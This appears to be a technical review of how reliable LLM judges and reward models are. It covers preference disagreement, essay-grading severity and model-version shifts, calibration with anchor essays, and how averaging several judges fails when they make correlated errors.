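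*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that a pooled model cannot distinguish pairs on which everyone agrees from pairs that split people evenly. This is true if the model learns only from majority labels. A Bradley-Terry model that learns from every label can give both options in an evenly split pair the same score, though Zhang and colleagues' models barely did so in practice. Even a perfect pooled model could not distinguish opposite tastes from a lack of preference, but a personalised model could.

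Estimates of how far users depart from the average can depend heavily on the ranking method. *SlopBench* (2026) cites a study in which Garbacea and colleagues fitted a separate Bradley-Terry ranking of chatbots for each of 115 arena voters. The average correlation between these rankings and the overall ranking was 0.04. With Elo ratings, it was 0.43. The voters' tastes were the same in both calculations, so much of the difference must come from how each method handles a small number of votes.

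Small samples are also the main obstacle to personalisation. A user may supply a few dozen comparisons at most, and models of individual toxicity raters improved by only one to three points for the average rater. Personalisation is most promising for preferences on matters such as length and format, which probably recur across many requests. It doesn't help a developer choose a policy that has to be the same for everyone.

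### Creative writing as the hard case

In creative writing there is usually no fact to check, so low accuracy could easily come from differences in taste. For *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2025) built WritingPreferenceBench from 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts, including stories, poems and advertisements. They removed texts with serious grammatical or factual errors, then had trained annotators score the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality.

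Scalar reward models in the table output only a score, while generative reward models write their reasoning before giving a verdict. The judges are general-purpose language models not trained specifically for the task.

| Type | Models | English: average and range | Chinese: average and range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward models | 4 | 52% (47–63%) | 53% (51–56%) |
| Generative reward models | 3 | 67% (57–82%) | 62% (50–73%) |
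| Judges | 14 | 55% (46–69%) | 52% (42–63%) |

The 81.8% accuracy that Ying and colleagues highlight for generative reward models is the English result of a single model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B. A larger model from the same series reached 62.5%, and OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored only 48.1% as a judge, so written reasoning is not enough to ensure high accuracy.

Human disagreement cannot explain most of the low scores. The accuracy ceiling must be at least as high as the best genuine result, so if the 81.8% is sound, models near 50% are at least 30 points below what can be predicted from the texts. Without that result, the next best English score is still 68.7%. Ying and colleagues also kept only pairs with a score gap of at least one point, and the preferred English texts averaged 2.9 against 1.6 for the others. Their requirement that two of three annotators agree removes few pairs, because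 at least two always agree unless someone records a tie.

The benchmark gives no rate of human agreement on the final pairs, so the ceiling on accuracy is unknown. The preferred English texts averaged 1,450 words and the others 840, although Ying and colleagues describe the texts as matched for length. Two unrelated scalar models also have identical English scores in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying error. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reuses 263 of the pairs to test judges, so any problems with the labels carry over.

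Later results suggest that training data matters more than the type of reward model. On a different creative-writing benchmark, *UniCreative* (2026) reports 80.7% accuracy for its generative reward model, about 78% for the best scalar models and 73.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a judge. Scalar models can therefore predict writing preferences, at least on some datasets.

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, separated model error from disagreement more directly. They predicted which stories on a Reddit writing forum would get many upvotes. One model used a language model's scores on up to 144 written criteria, such as whether the rhythm holds when someone reads the story aloud. Its ROC AUC was 0.665, and adding more criteria would have raised it to only about 0.668. A model trained directly on the stories and votes reached 0.79,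 or about 0.73 after the researchers allowed for irrelevant clues in the data.

The difference of 0.06 to 0.12 is a pattern in readers' choices that the criteria missed, so it cannot be random disagreement. Better prompts would have added at most 0.05, and stronger judges at most about 0.03. The gap between 0.79 and 1.0 is harder to interpret because it could include readers' tastes, chance in who saw a story, and patterns that the trained model also missed.

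How much people disagree about writing depends on what they are asked. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) reports kappas of 0.27 to 0.39 among experts who applied pass-or-fail tests to aspects of 48 stories, such as plot structure and character. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), pairs of annotators agreed 77% to 85% of the time on which of two stories was better overall. One story came from a newly trained model and the other from a small baseline model, so the difference in quality was probably often obvious.

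### More labels per pair or more pairs

Developers with a fixed budget have to choose between asking several people about each pair and collecting single labels for more pairs. Gooding and Mansoor (2023) studied a related question in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Using data from *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, they trained four reward models, each on 2,000 pairs of summaries chosen by how strongly labellers had agreed. The model trained on pairs with a range of agreement levels was the most accurate on new pairs, and the one trained on the pairs with the lowest agreement was the least accurate.

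They also compared the models' scores with the SummEval experts' ratings, using a rank correlation:

| Training pairs | Coherence | Consistency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Range of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.60 |

The poor result for the lowest-agreement pairs makes sense, because the majority label on an evenly split pair is close to random. The other differences are less reliable. Gooding and Mansoor say the random sample had a similar mix of agreement to the set chosen to span a range of agreement, yet the two models' correlations with consistency were 0.69 and 0.35. Chance in the choice of pairs or in training can apparently produce differences this large.

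Because all four sets had the same number of pairs, the study does not show whether the extra labels were worth their cost. In the more informative 2020 data, three labels per pair cost three times as much as one but raised agreement with researchers only from 72% to 77%. Excluding labels that annotators were unsure about made the reward model less accurate, and excluding workers with low agreement did not help. For training an ordinary reward model, single labels on more pairs are therefore probably a better use of money than several labels per pair.

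A test set needs several labels per pair, because one label per pair is enough to measure a model's accuracy but not the ceiling on that accuracy. Models that predict a variance probably need several labels per pair in training too. With 12,000 labels, a developer could use 10,000 on separate training pairs and 2,000 on a test set of 400 pairs. Four people would label each test pair, and one of them would label it again later. The test set would measure accuracy to within about four percentage points and give estimates of the ceilings for pooled and personalised models.

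## Essay grading: severity, repeat scoring and model updates

The cases so far mostly concern variation in the human reference scores. A judge's own scores also vary with the model, the run and the version the provider currently offers. The consequences are clear in essay grading, where a judge can rank essays sensibly and still fail students who should pass.

### An audit of twelve judges

For *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) fixed the hypotheses and decision rules before having twelve language models score 2,377 essays. The set included 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. ENEM essays receive up to 200 points for each of five competencies, 1,000 in total. The other 1,400 were English school essays from four sets in ASAP, where two trained raters had scored every essay.

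The judges came from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Alibaba, and each scored every essay at least three times. One judge, Claude Sonnet 4, became unavailable before the English scoring began. The table breaks down the variance in total scores for the Portuguese essays.

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Essay | 56.7% |
| Judge severity | 16.7% |
| Judge-by-essay interaction | 14.3% |
| Differences between runs | 7.8% |
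| Essay topic | 3.5% |
| Judge-by-topic interaction | 1.0% |

Severity is the largest source of disagreement between judges, ahead of differences in how they rank the essays. Given these components, two runs of the same judge would correlate at about 0.91, and single scores from two different judges at about 0.72. If the level of the scores matters as well as their order, the coefficient for a single score falls from 0.72 to 0.60.

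### Why correlation misses severity

The table shows half of the judges, with their average difference from the human score on the Portuguese essays.

| Judge | Average difference, in points | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −127 | 0.55 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 |

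The most lenient and the harshest judge, Llama 3.3 and Sonnet 4.6, are 219 points apart. That is about 44 points per competency, more than one of ENEM's 40-point scoring steps. Yet all twelve correlations lie between 0.47 and 0.56. Pearson correlation does not depend on each rater's average, so subtracting 219 points from every score a judge gives would not change it.

Trained human raters differ far less in severity than model judges do. On the English essays, the two human raters' averages differed by no more than 1% of the scale, while the gap between the harshest and most lenient model judges was 15% to 33%. A range across eleven judges will naturally exceed the gap between two people, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations and found that the judges' was 8 to 15 times as large as the human raters'.

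Severity also depends on how the grading instructions are worded. When Sunkavalli reworded the English instructions, the judges' order from lenient to harsh changed considerably, with a rank correlation of only 0.56, so a severity figure for one English prompt may not hold for another. The order was more stable in Portuguese, where the correlation was 0.89.

The main weakness of the audit is its Portuguese reference scores. They come from websites that correct practice essays, and the dataset gives one set of scores per essay without saying who gave them. This makes it impossible to estimate how reliable the scores are or how closely a judge could correlate with them, so a correlation near 0.5 could reflect poor judging, noisy human scores or both. The 219-point range between judges does not depend on the reference scores, because all the judges scored the same essays. However, each judge's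 severity is measured against those scores, so if the websites mark generously, −189 overstates how harsh Sonnet 4.6 is.

The English scores allow a better comparison. In one set, the best judge agreed with a trained rater more closely than the second trained rater did, with correlations of 0.69 and 0.62. By the square-root formula, the ceiling there is about 0.79, so the judge still had room to improve.

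### Severity at a pass mark

Sunkavalli found that 56% of all essays would pass on the human reference score but fail on Nova Lite's unadjusted score if the pass mark were 600 out of 1,000. In one English set, two trained raters scored the essays. With one rater's scores as the standard and a pass mark of 4 out of 6, the other rater wrongly failed 4% of all essays, while the judges wrongly failed between 11% and 86%, with a median of 66%.

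Adding a constant to every score would solve this only if a judge were equally harsh on good and bad essays. On the Portuguese essays, the judges averaged 62 points above the human score for the weakest fifth and 216 points below it for the strongest fifth. Some of that pattern is a statistical artefact, because the essays with the lowest human scores include some that people underrated by chance. To remove this artefact, Sunkavalli grouped English essays by one rater's scores and compared the judges with the other rater. The judges compressed the scale in two of the four essay sets, showed no such pattern in the third and stretched it in the fourth.

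Other studies also find that model scores are compressed. Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, had 18 open-weight models score 1,000 English essays from 1 to 6. Scores of 2, 3 or 4 made up 97% of the models' scores and 85% of the human raters' scores. The median model's scores varied 0.62 times as much as the human scores. Human agreement on this dataset is about 0.745, so a judge that gave every essay its expected human score would have a ratio of about 0.86. Noise in the human scores therefore explains only part of the compression.

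Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, found that three commercial models overmarked weak psychology assignments and undermarked strong ones from three British universities. The best weighted kappa was 0.62 at Cambridge, 0.42 at Nottingham and 0.35 at Manchester Metropolitan, and no model was best at all three. Each assignment had only one agreed mark, so these data cannot show how much of the disagreement comes from the human markers.

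### Predictions that failed

Sunkavalli expected severity to distort rankings of the judges. If so, subtracting each judge's severity should change which judges agree best with people, as measured by weighted kappa. Sixteen pairs of judges swapped places, but the largest reversal was 0.029, and chance alone could produce reversals of up to about 0.107. The test could have missed smaller effects, but it provides no evidence that severity leads developers to choose the wrong judge.

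Agreement with people clearly changed in four of the five model updates, contrary to a second prediction that updates would change severity but not agreement. A developer who tracks only kappa would therefore notice many updates, but would not learn whether the new version is harsher or by how much.

The result on halo, the tendency to let one overall impression influence every sub-score, is less settled. An essay with good arguments, for example, might also get a high mark for grammar. Sunkavalli measured halo by removing the effects of the essay's overall quality, the rater's severity and the difficulty of each competency, then correlating what was left of the sub-scores. The average correlation was 0.264 for the judges on the Portuguese essays and 0.148 for trained raters on English ones. The difference narrowly exceeded the 0.10 margin Sunkavalli had set in advance.

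That comparison mixed two languages and two sets of criteria. Sunkavalli therefore had the judges score the same English essays as the trained raters, on the same qualities, and the result reversed.

| English essay set | Judges' halo, range | Judges' halo, median | The two trained raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

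In neither set did any judge show more halo than the human rater who showed the most. The second comparison is fairer but still fragile, because the human raters' values were between 0.00 and 0.26 when Sunkavalli analysed them without the judges. Sunkavalli considers the question open and acknowledges that the second check might never have happened if the first had found no excess halo.

### Scoring the same essay again

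Repeating a score with a model costs little, and few repeats are necessary. Nine of the twelve judges reached a self-consistency of 0.80 with a single score per essay, and the other three needed two. The temperature setting, 0.7 in the main study, accounted for 38% to 100% of the run-to-run variance, depending on the judge. Setting the temperature to zero changed the judges' average scores by at most nine points, so it makes a harsh judge more consistent but not more lenient.

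Averaging repeated runs has the same limitation. Sonnet 4.6's root-mean-square error on the Portuguese essays was 243 points after Sunkavalli averaged three runs. If its run-to-run variance is typical of the panel, a single run would have an error of about 246 points, and averaging an unlimited number of runs would reduce the error only to 242. In three of the four sets of English essays, the best judge's three-run average came no closer to the human scores than a second trained rater did.

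*Rating Roulette* reports lower consistency. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open-weight models three times each and used Krippendorff's alpha to measure each model's agreement with itself.

| Judge | Factual consistency of summaries | MT-Bench comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Even Qwen3 gave the same MT-Bench verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. A majority vote over three runs did improve these judges' accuracy, matching the human labels on summaries 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points more often than a single run. Voting removes random errors, which these judges made often, but the essay judges' errors were mostly systematic. Haldar and Hockenmaier also conclude that turning off sampling reduces accuracy, but the evidence is weak because the reductions were 0.2 to 0.7 points, no larger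 than the standard deviation between ordinary runs.

Some newer models are much more consistent across repeat runs. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 94% of items the same score in all three runs at temperature zero, but the alpha between two different judges was only 0.63.

*Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) reports single-run reliability of 0.85 to 0.94 for three commercial models rating simulated counselling sessions, and 0.20 for a single human expert. These figures are not comparable because the model figures measure agreement between runs of the same model, while the human figure measures agreement between different people.

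Temperature zero does not guarantee identical output either. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, sent a model 100 requests to rank ten candidate solutions and sent the same requests again the next day. The full ranking matched in 78 cases and the top choice in 95. Repeats on a single day matched no more often than repeats on different days, so an overnight update is an unlikely cause. A known explanation is that providers process many users' requests together, and the grouping slightly changes the calculations. Many of the candidates were nearly tied, so their order was especially sensitive to such changes.

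### When the provider changes the model

All five version changes in Sunkavalli's audit shifted severity by more than chance would explain.

| Change | Shift in average score, in points |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

The two Sonnet updates moved scores in opposite directions, so users cannot predict the next shift from the last one. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 from one year to the next would record a 133-point fall even if its students wrote equally well in both years.

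Sunkavalli used all the models through one hosting platform, so changes in the platform's software could have contributed to the shifts. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, avoided this problem by fixing the exact weights of three pairs of open models, which they used to score machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma 4 was harsher than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although its written comments were specific to each proposal.

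When a judge is updated, Zhang and Yang recommend recalibrating if only the level of the scores has moved, rescoring everything if the order has changed, and not using the new judge if it no longer distinguishes good work from bad. They propose using about 200 calls on a sample of items of known quality to check which has happened. The order of the proposals changed in all three pairs by more than repeat runs of one version would explain, so even the Qwen update was not purely a change in severity.

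In peer review, a model update can greatly change how many papers are rated acceptable. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.5 review 183 randomly chosen submissions to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference. Opus 4.6 rated 62% of them on the accept side of the scale and Opus 5.5 rated 10% on that side, compared with about 24% of all human reviews at the conference. On another 57 submissions, the two versions' estimates of each paper's rank correlated at 0.73, but their accept rates differed by 44 percentage points.

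Telling both versions that about 30% of submissions are accepted did not help. In a smaller sample, Opus 4.6 then favoured accepting 92% of submissions and Opus 5.5 favoured accepting 12%. The gap is partly due to the newer version writing more critical reviews. Guo removed the ratings from both versions' reviews and had each version rate the remaining text. Using the newer version's text instead of the older one's lowered the accept rate by 35 points on average, whichever version did the rating.

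Guo got more consistent decisions by using a separate cutoff for each version. When each version accepted its top 30%, they made the same decision on about 46 of 56 papers, up from 32 with their raw ratings. But of the 17 papers each version accepted, only about 12 were accepted by both.

### What calibration and monitoring recover

Researchers use anchor essays, which humans have scored, to align a judge's scores with the human scale. Sunkavalli tested several ways of using them and measured the judges' average error on other Portuguese essays.

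| Correction | Anchor essays | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Subtract the average difference | 10 | 167 |
| Subtract the average difference | 30 | 162 |
| Subtract the average difference | 100 | 160 |
| Also adjust the spread of the scores | 100 | 154 |
| Match scores by percentile | 100 | 178 |

Ten essays provide most of the improvement. The remaining error comes from disagreement about particular essays and from noise in the human scores, and a general correction can't remove either. At the 600-point pass mark, subtracting the average difference reduced the share of essays that Nova Lite wrongly failed from 56% to 10%, but raised the share it wrongly passed from 1% to 16%. A quarter of the essays were still misclassified, and Sunkavalli concludes that none of the judges should make pass-fail decisions alone.

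Fresh anchors also work after a model update. Recalibrating with 100 of them removed, on average, the false 133-point drop in scores between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and 95% of individual recalibrations were within 13 points of the correct level.

A school can detect an update by having the old and new versions score the same small set of essays. Sunkavalli found that 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five changes at least 86% of the time. The difference between versions had a standard deviation of 47 to 104 points across essays, so the average difference over 20 essays has a standard error of about 11 to 23 points. A 133-point shift is easy to detect with that precision, but the 19-point shift between the Opus versions took about 100 essays to detect reliably. The school needs to have the old version's scores for the set before the provider withdraws that version.

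Asking for each sub-score in a separate call reduced halo in five of the six judges tested, and median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16. For ENEM, this takes five calls per essay instead of one.

Human-scored anchor essays align a judge with their scorers, including any habits those scorers share. Rangel and Davalos found that a formula based only on essay length, calibrated on 100 human-scored essays, reached a weighted kappa of 0.69, while the best open-weight model reached 0.60 without calibration. Combining length with the three best models raised kappa to 0.76, about the same as agreement between two people. Human scores correlated with length at 0.73 and the median model's scores at only 0.42, so adding length made the scores more like the human ones. This improved the grading only if the longer essays deserved their higher marks.

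The newest models may need less correction. On 50 of the same essays, Claude Fable 5.1 had a weighted kappa of 0.75 without calibration, although the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.59 to 0.85. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) also reports that models scored Estonian exam essays about as accurately and consistently as human raters, but recommends that people remain responsible for the final marks.

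### Trained raters and AI raters on the AP Chinese exam

Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, compared human and AI raters on writing tasks from AP Chinese, an exam American students can take for college credit. Thirty college students each wrote two stories based on pictures and answered two emails. Two trained AP raters and seven AI raters, including ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored the 120 texts from 0 to 6. The table shows the variance components except task difficulty.

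| Component | Stories: people | Stories: AI | Emails: people | Emails: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Rater severity | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Student-by-task | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Student-by-rater | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Task-by-rater | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| Residual | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.40 |

The AI raters' residual is more than four times as large as the human raters'. The analysis does not separate repeat runs, so some of this residual may be run-to-run noise that averaging would reduce. For emails, the largest source of error for both human and AI raters was that students did well on one email and badly on the other. Adding raters cannot reduce this error. With two tasks of each type and two raters, the generalizability coefficient was 0.81 for human raters and 0.71 for AI raters.

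The AI raters differed little in overall severity, unlike the judges in Sunkavalli's audit, but their severity changed from task to task. One AI rater's average score fell from 4.24 on the first email to 3.07 on the second, while another's rose from 3.41 to 3.90. A correction based on the first email would have made some scores on the second less accurate. The ENEM judges' severity was more stable across topics, probably because all the topics used the same five competencies. When Sunkavalli asked for one overall score instead, some judges' severity changed by as much as 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores. Anchor essays should therefore come from the same task as the essays to be graded and be scored on the same criteria.

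Song and colleagues also projected that one person and two AI raters would give more reliable scores than three AI raters. But for emails, adding a second AI rater to a panel of one person and one AI rater would lower reliability, because all raters counted equally and the AI share of the score would rise from half to two thirds. Keeping the human score at half the total would avoid this.

These projections are rough because they are based on 30 students and two human raters. They also treat any judgment the AI raters share as part of the true score, so a more reliable mixed score may not be closer to what trained raters would give.

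## Safety classification: what adding more judges achieves

Running a harsh essay judge again produces another harsh score, so a developer might add different judges instead. How much this helps depends on whether the judges make different mistakes. The most detailed data on this come from AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons that tests whether chatbots' answers are safe.

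### A few borderline answers

For *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) gave four chatbots 36 AILuminate prompts on hazards such as hate speech and violent crime, and kept 141 of the answers. Three judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) labelled each answer safe or unsafe eight times for every combination of five instruction wordings and three temperatures, which produced 50,760 labels. The table shows how two statistical models divide the variance of single labels, excluding differences in the judges' overall severity.

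| Source | Linear model | Logit model |
|---|---|---|
| Item-by-judge interaction | 44.2% | 87.0% |
| Residual | 28.5% | 1.8% |
| Answers within a hazard category | 17.9% | 7.2% |
| Hazard categories | 4.2% | 0.0% |
| Item-by-prompt interaction | 4.0% | 2.8% |
| Everything else | 1.2% | 1.2% |

The largest source is judges disagreeing about particular answers. Every component that involves prompt wording or temperature is below 5%.

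About 94% of the labels were "safe", and most answers were clear cases. The item-by-judge interaction comes from the few borderline answers, where the judges differed over whether a chatbot's refusal was adequate. Suppose three judges all accept 94 of 100 answers, and each objects to a different two of the other six. They disagree about only 6% of the answers, but the interaction makes up all of the variance because the judges object equally often and never to the same answer.

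The linear model treats labels as the numbers 0 and 1. The logit model uses log-odds, so a rise in the chance of a "safe" label from 98% to 99.5% counts as much as a rise from 50% to 80%. This magnifies differences near 0% and 100%, where the probabilities for most of these labels lie, and the interaction's share is twice as large as in the linear model.

The largest source of variance is the same in both models, but the 87% estimate is imprecise. The logit model fixes the residual variance at π²/3, or about 3.3. If that is 1.8% of the total, the interaction has a standard deviation of about 12.6, enough to multiply the odds of a "safe" label by roughly 300,000. Estimates tend to be this extreme when a judge almost always gives the same label to the same answer.

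Messing also tested whether the judges disagreed because some were weaker than others. Nine judges in three groups labelled 24 AILuminate answers. The interaction's share was 24% for the original judges, 28% for three open-weight models, and 61% for GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Messing concludes that frontier judges disagree more. However, the share for the original judges was 44% on the larger sample, so the result may be due to one or two borderline answers.

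### More items, judges or repeats

The average safe rate was 94.2%, with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. Messing's decision study projects how the error variance would change under other designs:

| Change | Error variance | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many answers | −38.7% | 1.1 |
| Five more repeats | Under 0.1% change | 1.4 |
| One judge instead of three | +106% | 2.0 |

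Doubling the number of answers is projected to cut the variance by 38.7%. It would halve the variance if all of it shrank with more answers, so the projection implies that about 77% does. The other 23% comes from effects such as a judge's reaction to a particular wording, which more answers would not reduce.

Repeats achieve little because the residual is already an average over thousands of labels. Using one repeat instead of eight would raise the variance by only one or two percent. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern when three judges checked chatbots' answers against lists of factual claims. Scores varied by 0.15 to 0.18 points when the same judges graded the same answers again, and by 0.25 to 0.45 when the chatbots answered again. But leaving out one judge changed 11% to 22% of the verdicts.

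The error added by relying on one judge depends on the scoring format. When Messing's judges assessed the political ideology of chatbot answers, using only one judge raised the error variance by 23% for ratings from 1 to 5 and by 101% for pairwise choices.

The 106% increase for safety labels leaves out judge severity, which does not average out over answers. In another version of Messing's analysis that includes it, severity accounts for 43.8% of the error variance of the average safe rate, and item-by-judge interaction for 16.7%. Three judges give only a very rough estimate of severity, but the practical conclusion is the same. Using three judges with three wordings and no repeats would cut the standard error by 49% compared with one judge and one wording, at nine times the cost. The full design would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost.

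### Why ordinary confidence intervals get worse with more items

When one judge with one wording labels $N$ answers, the error variance of the average has the form

$$\frac{A}{N} + B$$

$A$ covers differences between answers and disagreements about particular answers, while $B$ covers the judge's severity and the overall effect of the wording. An ordinary confidence interval includes only the first term, so it keeps narrowing around a value that may be wrong.

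Suppose a panel of judges would label 94% of answers safe on average, while one of its members would label 91% safe. With 100 answers, that judge's 95% confidence interval is about ±5.6 points and includes the panel's 94% roughly four times in five. With 2,000 answers, the interval narrows to about ±1.3 points and almost never includes 94%.

Messing found this effect in votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two chatbots' answers. Intervals from one judge and one wording included the average over all judges and wordings about 95% of the time with 100 comparisons, but only 78% with 2,000. For the safety labels, ordinary intervals included the overall average for 80% of single configurations (one judge, wording and temperature), while intervals that allowed for differences between judges and wordings included it for 93%. For the ideology ratings, the figures were 49% and 93%.

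In all these tests, the target is the average rate across the judges and wordings that Messing used. An interval can reliably include that average and still miss the rate that people would give.

### Testing the average against nine people

Messing compared judges with nine human raters on a different task, identifying propaganda in 50 chatbot answers about state institutions. The raters' alpha was only 0.38, but their mean rating had a reliability of 0.85, so their majority label is a reasonable reference.

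Single configurations matched the majority on 66% to 84% of the answers, with an average of 76.3%. Averaging over judges and temperatures raised agreement to 80.2%. That gain is about two answers out of 50, so it is weak evidence by itself. Averaging did better than 73% of randomly drawn configurations. The best single configuration still beat averaging, but a developer could not have identified it without human labels.

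In a larger test on 4,676 Chatbot Arena comparisons, averaging three judges and five wordings raised agreement with the human vote (excluding ties) from 67.0% to 72.5% when the judges rated each answer separately. When they compared the two answers directly, agreement rose only from 68.3% to 69.6%.

Disagreement between configurations also helps show which answers need human review. In the propaganda test, accuracy was 100% on the third of answers where the configurations varied least and 54.6% on the third where they varied most. The low figure is partly inevitable because configurations that give different labels cannot all match the majority. The 100% is more informative because configurations that agree could all have been wrong.

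### Rotating judges across items

Having every judge score every answer multiplies the cost. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) proposes rotating the judges so that each scores an equal share of the answers.

Their proof compares three ways to spend $B$ judge calls on each of $n$ questions. A score is the tested model's true ability plus the effects of the question, the particular answer and the judge's severity, along with a residual. The last three have variances $\sigma^2_\beta$, $\sigma^2_\gamma$ and $\sigma^2_\varepsilon$, and the severities of the $K$ judges add up to zero. Apart from the variance due to the choice of questions, the average score then has the variance

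$$V_{\text{all}} = \frac{K\sigma^2_\beta + \sigma^2_\varepsilon}{nB}, \qquad V_{\text{random}} = \frac{\sigma^2_\beta + \sigma^2_\gamma + \sigma^2_\varepsilon}{nB}, \qquad V_{\text{rotating}} = \frac{\sigma^2_\beta + \sigma^2_\varepsilon}{nB}$$

If all $K$ judges score each answer, their severities cancel, but the budget covers only one $K$th as many answers. Choosing one judge at random for each answer covers more answers but leaves some severity uncancelled by chance. Rotation avoids both problems, so its variance is never higher than that of the other two methods.

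Zhu and colleagues tested this on MT-Bench with five judges and three chatbots. Their variance estimates for the answers of Qwen 2.5 7B imply the following errors for a budget of 80 calls:

| Design | Standard error, in points out of 10 |
|---|---|
| One judge, 80 questions | 0.99 |
| Five judges, 16 questions | 0.36 |
| Random judge for each of 80 questions | 0.23 |
| Rotating judges over 80 questions | 0.20 |

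Most of the benefit comes from no longer relying on one judge, which random assignment already achieves. Zhu and colleagues found that, with five calls per question, rotation had 30% to 35% less variance than random assignment. The reduction is only 8% to 9% if the 80 questions are treated as a sample from a larger set, because the choice of questions then adds variance that rotation cannot remove.

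Rotating judges works better for averages than for decisions about single answers, because each answer's label still depends on which judge labeled it. Rotation also does not cancel judges' disagreements about particular items, which are the largest component in the AILuminate labels.

The severities add up to zero because Zhu and colleagues define each judge's severity as its difference from the panel's average. This makes the panel's average the standard, so rotation reproduces any biases in that average. Three of the five judges were also the chatbots being tested. Qwen 2.5 7B gave its own answers 8.02 and GPT-5.2's answers 7.91, while GPT-5.2 gave Qwen's answers 6.10 and its own 8.67. Rotation reduces the influence of each model's self-preference to a fifth but does not remove it.

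A panel's average can also be a poor standard when the judges disagree too much. In Messing's pairwise ideology test, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the first answer 5% to 15% of the time, GPT-4o 22% to 34%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash 55% to 71%. The average was 34%, which Messing describes as combining "three incompatible answers".

### Errors that judges share

Averaging removes the errors that judges do not share and keeps the ones they do. Suppose $k$ judges have errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and any two judges' errors have a correlation of $\rho$. The variance of their average error is

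$$\text{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{1}{k^2}\left[k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)\rho\sigma^2\right]$$

$$= \sigma^2\left[\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right]$$

Adding judges reduces only the error that the judges don't share. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging three judges leaves 73% of a single judge's error variance, averaging ten leaves 64%, and no number of judges can bring it below 60%. In general, a panel of $k$ judges with error correlation $\rho$ is equivalent to $k/(1+(k-1)\rho)$ independent judges, which can never exceed $1/\rho$.

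Messing's decision study cannot detect shared errors, just as Kishore's analysis could not detect the simulated judges' shared preference for longer requests. Measuring shared errors requires labels from outside the panel.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine judges from seven model families label sentence pairs from MNLI, the dataset that Elangovan and colleagues also used. A judge's label counted as an error if it differed from the majority label of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. At that correlation, nine judges are worth 2.2 independent ones, and adding more would raise this to at most about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

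The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best judge and 67.5% for the average judge. Kohli emphasises the comparison with the best judge, but finding that judge takes human labels. The panel was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than a judge chosen at random would be on average.

Human disagreement does not explain most of the correlation between judges' errors in Kohli's study, even though two thirds of the items had medium or high disagreement. Disagreement can add to the correlation because if 55 people choose one label and 45 another, nine judges who all choose the second label are all counted as wrong. But when Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement, the average correlation was only 0.06.

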